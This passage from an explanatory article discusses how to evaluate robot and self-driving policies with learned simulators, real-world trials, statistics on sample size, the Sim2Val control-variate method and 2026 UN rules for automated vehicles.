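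Yin and colleagues compared a simulator trained on six hours of play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. With play data, the perceptual difference between generated and real frames was 17.5% lower for missed grasps and 13% to 14% lower for sliding, slipping and collisions, but only 2% lower for successful trials. Because this test compares only frames, it shows that play data improves the prediction of failures, not the grading of policies. Yin and colleagues also say that their simulator's grades correlate strongly with real performance.

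ProWorld's examples of failure came from a hand-built simulator. Wang and colleagues replayed successful trajectories in it with the arm shifted slightly off target, let the simulated physics determine the outcome, and kept the trials in which the object hardly rose. These examples made up 10% of the data in the final round of training on the target robot. A hand-built simulator can therefore still be a useful source of failures that would be tedious to collect on a real robot, as long as it simulates misses accurately.

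Both Tu and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained their simulators on altered actions without recordings of what happens after those actions. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by shifting the arm, and had their simulators generate several videos for each altered sequence. Automatic scorers then rated the videos, and training made the higher-rated ones more likely. When Tu and colleagues rewarded only physical plausibility, the simulator tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible movements that contradicted the commanded actions, so they also had to reward it for following the actions.

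### Policies that trained in the simulator

Overestimating success is a more serious problem if developers use the same simulator to train a policy and to test it. Suppose a careful grasp takes six seconds and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hasty one takes three seconds and succeeds 30% of the time. If the simulator turns 85% of misses into successful lifts, the hasty grasp appears to succeed about 90% of the time (30% + 0.85 × 70%). A policy trained in this simulator to work quickly will learn the hasty grasp, and it will score highly when tested there.

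A milder version of this problem arises when developers choose the highest-graded of several finished policies. The winner's grade will usually be too high (the optimizer's curse), so they need to measure its success somewhere else.

Yin and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning inside their simulator and then ran them on a real robot, where they report improvements in success of up to 65%. This is good evidence that the simulator is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the simulator scored those policies correctly.

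On 90 tasks in LIBERO, Tu and colleagues had a planner use HF-WM's predictions to choose one of four movement sequences at each decision. The success rate in LIBERO rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. This small gain is more believable than a large gain measured inside HF-WM would be, because it was measured independently of HF-WM.

### Policies unlike the ones used for validation

A simulator that grades some policies correctly may grade others incorrectly because of distribution shift. Quevedo and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA, a robot policy that had produced some of their simulator's training data. They then added noise to its actions, which made the policy nearly useless in LIBERO.

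| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with a lot of noise | 0% | 12% |

The simulator underrated the familiar policy and overrated all three noisy ones. It ranked the noisy versions correctly among themselves, but it put one that succeeds 9% of the time above OpenVLA without noise, which succeeds 67% of the time (first row, averaged from the reported results). Quevedo and colleagues' claim that the simulator preserves the ranking of policies therefore holds among the noisy versions but not across all four policies. For these four, the mean maximum rank violation is about 0.29, or 29 percentage points.

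The predicted lead of 8 points could easily be due to chance, since the 50% has a standard error of 15 points. But OpenVLA should have led by 58 points, so the simulator missed nearly all of the difference.

The simulator underrated the familiar policy most on the longest tasks, where OpenVLA scores 47% in LIBERO but only 16% in the simulator. This could be due to the drift that builds up when a simulator runs on its own output. Quevedo and colleagues show objects that vanish or turn into something else, and a policy can't pick up an object that has vanished. A simulator can therefore underrate a competent policy while also showing a clumsy policy's misses as successes.

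Developers want to compare new policies with old ones, and a new policy may approach objects from another angle or move faster. They would rarely compare a policy with a copy deliberately spoiled by random noise, which is an extreme change. A better test would leave one kind of policy out of the simulator's training and validation data, then measure how well the simulator grades it. None of the correlations in this section includes such a test, although WMBench does keep its test scenes separate from the training data.

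ProWorld's result has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator on the tasks and robot they tested, and they needed real success rates to check its predictions. A team with a new robot or task would have to collect new recordings for fine-tuning, then run at least some real trials to check whether the simulator still worked.

### Mistakes by the judge

The success rate in a generated world also depends on who or what decides that a trial has succeeded. If the judge recognises a fraction h of the successes and mistakes a fraction f of the failures for successes, a policy with success rate p gets a grade of

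p · h + (1 − p) · f

Quevedo and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, on videos with known results. It recognised 95% of the successes in LIBERO and 81% of those in videos of a real robot, and it rarely labelled a failure a success. Suppose a judge recognises 81% of successes and labels 5% of failures as successes. Two policies that succeed 60% and 55% of the time would then get grades of 51% and 47%, which are too low but rank the policies correctly.

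This works only if the judge is equally accurate for both policies. If the better policy tends to leave its arm between the camera and the bowl, the judge might recognise only 70% of its successes. The better policy would then score 44% and rank below the worse one. Li and colleagues similarly warn that, when the view is limited, the automatic scorer they used in training can reward a video that looks plausible but is physically wrong.

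Quevedo and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy on real videos, but they use it to grade generated ones, in which objects may be blurred or change shape. Its error rates on generated videos could be quite different. The simulator's errors and the judge's errors can also cancel out. If the simulator turns some failures into successes and the judge marks a similar number of successes as failures, the final success rate will look accurate until someone improves either the simulator or the judge.

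Li and colleagues had several people rate each generated video in their policy test instead of using an automatic judge. The raters did not know which simulator or policy had produced the video, and the majority rating counted. This is slower than automatic judging but still takes no robot time. A team that needs an automatic judge can have people label a sample of the generated videos from each policy and compute h and f separately for each policy.

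## What do tests in the real environment add, and how many are needed?

comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot, has published results from recordings, a simulator and public roads for one family of driving policies. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained three policies that turn the last two seconds of camera images into a steering curvature and an acceleration. Each has a large network that extracts features from the images and a small one that picks the action. The first policy's small network learned only from logs of human driving. The other two practised in simulators made from such logs, so their training included situations that their own steering had produced.

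### Two simulators made from recordings

The first simulator uses reprojection, which moves the contents of a recorded image to where they would appear from another camera position. A depth map gives the distance to whatever is visible at each pixel. If a camera with a focal length of 900 pixels moves half a metre sideways, a surface 10 metres away shifts in the image by 900 × 0.5/10 = 45 pixels, and one 50 metres away shifts by 9 pixels. Software then fills in anything the original camera couldn't see.

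Goff and colleagues report that the simulator's depth estimates are noisy, reflections and lighting are wrong at night, and other drivers don't react. The images also get worse as the simulated car moves away from its recorded position, so the developers usually keep it within 4 metres of that position. This is a tight limit for braking. If a policy starts to brake at 2 m/s² one second before the human did, and the human then brakes equally hard, the car is more than 4 metres behind its recorded position within three seconds.

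The flaws in the images also gave the policy a steering cue that is missing on a real road. They depend on how far and in which direction the car has moved from its recorded position, so a policy can learn to steer back by using the smears instead of the lane markings. It would then do well in the simulator but lack that cue on a real road, much like the network that braked only when the brake light was on.

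To discourage this, Goff and colleagues added random noise to the features, which limits the information reaching the small network to roughly 700 bits. A feature whose signal has three times the variance of the noise carries at most ½ · log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit, so 700 such features would reach the limit. But a cue such as "shifted left" needs only one bit, so the limit can't exclude it by itself. The limit may help because the large network learns to predict lane lines, road edges and the car in front, and information about these must fit within the same 700 bits. Goff and colleagues give no results for a policy trained without the limit, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made.

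The second simulator is learned. Its main version has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. It generates five frames per second from the previous two seconds of driving, the car's new position, and one second of frames from later in the recording. The generated video moves toward what those later frames show, so if they show a green light, the generated light turns green along the way.

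The later frames also remove DAgger's need for an expert to label what a drifting policy should have done. A model given the destination predicts a path back to it, and the policy learns to match that path without having the later frames. But this simulator would probably be a poor place to test a policy, because the later frames also pull the simulation towards the recorded ending, and the human driver's trip usually ended well.

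Goff and colleagues tested whether the generated images follow the car's commanded position. In 1,500 rollouts, they forced the car half a metre to one side over the first 25 frames, then used another network to estimate its position from the images. On average, the images showed a smaller shift than commanded, so a policy that drifts in this simulator trains on images that understate its error. Part of the shortfall may come from the measuring network, whose estimates of lane-line positions are off by about 16 centimetres on average even on real images. For that to happen, the network would have to underestimate shifts consistently, because random errors would mostly cancel out over 1,500 rollouts.

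### The same policies on recordings, in simulation and on the road

Goff and colleagues ran the replay test on 1,500 held-out recordings, measuring the average error of each policy's predicted path. They ran the closed-loop test in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator in which none of the policies had trained. The car started slightly off its usual line in 24 scenarios and had to return to where a human would drive. It had to complete a lane change in 20 others. The road results come from 500 openpilot users over about two months.

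| | Trained on logs | Trained with reprojection | Trained in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error in replay | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Returned to its place in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Road: share of driving time with the system on | – | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Road: share of distance with the system on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

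The log-trained policy has the best replay score but by far the worst driving results. The size of a replay difference also doesn't predict the size of the driving difference. The two simulator-trained policies differ by 0.025 in replay but drive about equally well in MetaDrive, while the log-trained policy scores only 0.008 better than the reprojection policy in replay and fails most of the tests that the reprojection policy passes. These tests start with the car out of position, which is rare in human driving, so the result is consistent with compounding error.

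The road trials show that policies trained in these simulators can steer real cars well enough for people to use them, which a simulator test could not have established. Only the two simulator-trained policies have road results, so the trials don't show how much of the gap between them and the log-trained policy would remain on a road. The log-trained policy failed to hold its lane in 19 of 24 MetaDrive tests, so comma.ai could hardly have given it to customers, though it might have coped better with real images than with MetaDrive's artificial-looking ones.

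The policies also controlled only the steering. A conventional radar cruise control handled the speed, so the road results are no evidence about braking.

### What a supervising driver can hide

openpilot drivers have to watch the road and take over when necessary, and Goff and colleagues' main measure is how much of the time they left the system on. This is a reasonable measure of usefulness, but drivers choose when to use the system. With the reprojection policy, it was on for 27.6% of the time and 48.1% of the distance, so the cars averaged about 2.4 times the speed with the system on as with it off. For the other policy, the ratio is about 2.6. Drivers probably used both policies mostly on fast, open roads and steered themselves through town.

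The policy trained in the learned simulator was on for slightly more of the distance, perhaps because drivers preferred it or because they happened to make more motorway trips. Goff and colleagues give no margin of error. The figures cover about 87,000 trips by 500 users. One user who gives up on the system changes the results of many trips, so the number of users is a better guide to the sample size.

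A takeover also ends the experiment just when the policy's response matters most. In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 12 m/s. The policy would start to brake after two and a half seconds, when the gap is 10 metres and braking a little harder than 3.2 m/s² would still prevent a collision. If a cautious supervisor brakes after two seconds, the record shows the takeover but not whether the policy would have hit the slower car. Testers can continue the scene in a simulator, but the answer then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

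Crash rates under supervision have a similar problem, because they depend on both the policy and its supervisor. Suppose one policy makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its drivers catch 99% of these errors. Another makes twice as many, and its drivers catch 99.5%. If every missed error leads to a crash, both policies crash once per 100,000 miles, but without the drivers the second would crash twice as often as the first. Drivers may also pay less attention as errors become rarer, so a better policy will not necessarily have fewer supervised crashes.

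### Four kinds of test on real vehicles

Developers can put a new policy on a vehicle in ways that differ in who has control and who chooses the situations.

| Test | Who controls the vehicle | Who chooses the situations | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | A human driver or an older policy | Ordinary traffic | The results of the new policy's actions |
| Closed track | The new policy | The testers | How often such situations arise on roads |
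| Supervised road test | The new policy, until the supervisor takes over | Ordinary traffic and the supervisor's choice of when to use it | What would have happened after each takeover |
| Unsupervised service | The new policy | Ordinary traffic in the service area | Other places, and events too rare to have occurred |

In shadow running, the new policy receives live sensor data from a vehicle in real traffic and computes what it would do, but software only records the output without carrying it out. The test is still open-loop, because the policy's decisions don't affect what happens next. A million miles of shadow running is therefore a replay test on a million miles of fresh data.

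Shadow running is still useful for checking whether the policy runs fast enough on the car's own computer, and it can find situations that no stored log contains. Developers can also save moments when the new policy and the driver disagree strongly, and use them for training or for tests in simulation. But agreement with the driver is no better evidence of good driving than a low replay error.

On a closed track, the policy's actions move a real car, and testers can stage situations that would be unacceptable on a public road, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They can repeat a scene with the dummy appearing half a second earlier or later. Because the tyres, brakes and sensor noise are real, track tests are a good check on a simulator's physics. But if a policy avoids the dummy in 98% of track tests, testers can't convert that figure into a crash rate unless they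 know how often pedestrians step out like that in ordinary traffic.

The crash record of an unsupervised service shows what happens without a supervisor's influence. This test also has the most serious consequences, so developers need good evidence from the other tests before they start it.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a robot succeeds in all of 20 trials. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

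(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A policy that fails one time in seven could easily succeed in every trial if there are only a few. When no failures are observed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

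One failure in 20 trials, rather than none, raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 14% to about 22%. The difference between 19 and 20 completed lane changes in MetaDrive could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between 5 and 24 successes in 24 trials is far too large to be explained that way.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and cover situations as varied as those the policy will face in use. Twenty successes with the same cup in the same place are good evidence for that setup, but weaker evidence for other cups or places.

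Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Suppose one really succeeds 70% of the time and the other 80%. A common standard is to run enough trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The number needed for each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

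Testing both policies takes about 580 trials in total. With only 20 trials each, a test would detect the difference about 11% of the time, and the worse policy would score higher about 18% of the time. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 95% one would take about 430 trials per policy.

Starting both policies from the same scenes reduces the number of tests needed, because some scenes are hard for every policy and comparing results scene by scene removes the effect of that difficulty. If the two policies' results have a correlation of 0.5 across scenes, about 146 scenes are enough, with each policy attempting each scene once.

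Crashes are much rarer than dropped cups. In a RAND study from 2016, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the same as for the robot, with miles in place of trials:

miles = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

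A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. If one death occurred during the test, they would need to drive about 435 million miles in total.

Even a system with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires completing 275 million miles without a death. The calculation also treats all the miles as evidence about one system, but developers change their software many times in twelve years. They can argue that miles driven with an older version are still informative, but this assumes the versions are similar enough.

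Researchers can learn more from fewer miles by counting less severe crashes, which are much more common. In a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless service, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than their estimate for human drivers in the same areas. They work for Waymo, and such comparisons depend on how well the human estimate matches the roads the robotaxis use and the times they drive. Still, neither a replay score nor a supervised test could replace this result, because it comes from closed-loop driving with nobody at the wheel.

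A test of 56.7 million miles is too short to show that a system causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.6 over that distance, so a system with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of causing none.

### Combining real and simulated trials

Most closed-loop driving tests take place in simulators, which Yu and colleagues attribute partly to the high cost of road tests. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how simulated trials can make a small number of real ones more informative without assuming that the simulator is accurate.

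Suppose a team wants to know how close a car typically comes to other vehicles at junctions.

1. Drive through n real junction scenes and measure the closest distance F in each.
2. Rebuild the same scenes in a simulator, run the same policy, and measure the simulated distance G.
3. Simulate k further scenes that have no real measurement.
4. Compare the average simulated distance in the n paired scenes with the average in the k extra ones. If the paired scenes have larger gaps in simulation, the real sample was probably easier than usual, so lower the real average accordingly.

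The formula, a standard statistical method called control variates, is

estimate = average F − β · (average G in paired scenes − average G in extra scenes)

where β depends on how strongly the simulated and real distances vary together. If the simulator exaggerates every distance by 2 metres, the error appears in both averages of G and cancels out. The simulator doesn't have to be right about the distances, as long as it is right about which scenes have larger gaps than others.

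With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var F / n) · [1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. The first factor is the variance from the real trials alone. With unlimited simulated scenes, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of this variance, one of 0.5 removes 25%, and one of 0.07 removes about 0.5%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method with a simulator that reconstructs real drives. For junctions, they had 138 paired scenes and 781 extra simulated ones. The real scenes alone gave an average closest distance of 10.6 metres, and the correction lowered this estimate to 9.6 metres. The variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%, which makes a confidence interval about 59% narrower. They would have needed 807 scenes to get an equally narrow interval from real driving alone. Across two measures and two kinds of road, the variance fell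 by roughly 70% to 83%.

These gains depend on a correlation of more than 0.9 between simulated and real results. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues gave a four-legged robot 200 velocity commands and measured how closely it followed each, both in reality and in simulation. The correlation was only 0.07, so the 400 extra simulated trials reduced the variance by only about 0.3%.

Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the real trials to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 real trials for the estimate, so the variance was only 6% lower than with all 200 real trials and no simulation. They say that matching their best reduction without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the trials used to train the network. Counting those trials, about 13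 real trials on top of the 200 would have had the same effect, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of trials.

The method can also combine simulations that need little compute with ones that need more. On nuPlan, Luo and colleagues used open-loop results to improve closed-loop estimates. In scenes near long vehicles, the displacement errors from the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.79, so 350 closed-loop runs combined with open-loop results were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs alone. Open-loop results can therefore reduce the number of closed-loop runs needed, even though they are unreliable for choosing between policies. This is possible because the correlation is across scenes, meaning that scenes with large errors in one test tend to have large errors in the other.

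Real trials remain necessary for several reasons. The variance still falls mainly with the number of real trials, however many simulated ones a team adds. Teams also need real trials to measure the correlation and cancel the simulator's errors. Finally, Luo and colleagues assume that the real and simulated scenes come from the same mix of situations, but test teams often deliberately collect unusual or dangerous situations.

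Finally, the method estimates an average, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that averages may miss the rare cases that matter most for safety. If no crash occurs in 138 real scenes, the real crash results don't vary, so the simulated results can't correlate with them and the method can't improve the estimated crash rate.

### Robots, websites and simulated customers

A single robot laboratory can rarely run hundreds of trials per policy, and one that tests its own policy may choose scenes that suit it. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) spread the work over seven institutions with the same type of robot. Each evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies on it without knowing which is which, and records which did better. They combined more than 600 of these comparisons into a ranking of seven policies. Blind comparison prevents evaluators from favouring a policy, and running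 both policies in the same scene makes each trial more informative. However, a ranking doesn't show how often even the best policy succeeds, which a team needs to know before deciding whether to use it.

The difference between replay and closed-loop tests also applies to software that operates websites. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people doing more than 2,000 tasks for *Mind2Web*, a benchmark that checks at each step whether the software picks the same button or menu as the person. The next page comes from the recording whatever the software picks, so the software never has to recover from a wrong click. If the person found a flight through the menu, software that uses the search box gets a low score even if its method works.

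*Online-Mind2Web*, which Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how many of 300 tasks a program can complete on live websites. Several of the newer programs did no better than one from early 2024, despite much higher scores on an earlier benchmark that also used live sites. So testing on live sites isn't enough if the tasks are too easy or the scoring is too lenient. Live sites also change, which makes it hard to repeat a test exactly, and some actions, such as paying for a flight, have real consequences.

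Tests of customer-service programs often use a language model to play the customer. These tests are closed-loop because the simulated customer replies to what the program writes. But the simulated customer is a learned simulator of a person, and it may be more patient than real customers or explain its problem more clearly. Developers can check it the way robot developers check their simulators, by having several programs serve both simulated and real customers and comparing the success rates.

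### What UN vehicle rules ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two sets of rules, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, have largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries applying a UN Regulation are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals, while a Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

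Both apply to systems that do all of the driving under defined conditions, including systems that sometimes hand control back to a person. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To do this, it submits a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, which an authority or designated assessor reviews. The rules don't prescribe a fixed series of tests.

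GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as parts of the required validation. According to the summary, a late amendment requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and identify its limitations. For a simulator like comma.ai's reprojection, those limitations would include the 4-metre range and traffic that doesn't react.

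Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. The European Commission has proposed guidance, separate from the regulation, on how to choose these tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal, assessors could run them in simulation if the tools are suitable, and could choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system is designed for. Tests at the edge and beyond can show how a system performs under distribution shift.

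After a system goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor its performance and report significant safety events. This evidence matters because no affordable test before launch could cover enough miles to measure a fatal crash rate.

The two sets of rules have different legal status. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, the forum established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026, and the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and others voted for it. Establishing it does not change any country's law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, says each member country is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't.

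The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of the binding UN Regulation to member countries on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day it is adopted, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, but would not apply in countries that object or postpone it.

Driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, like openpilot, are outside both sets of rules. They have their own binding regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which entered into force on 22 September 2024. It has sections on validating a system before approval and monitoring it in use.
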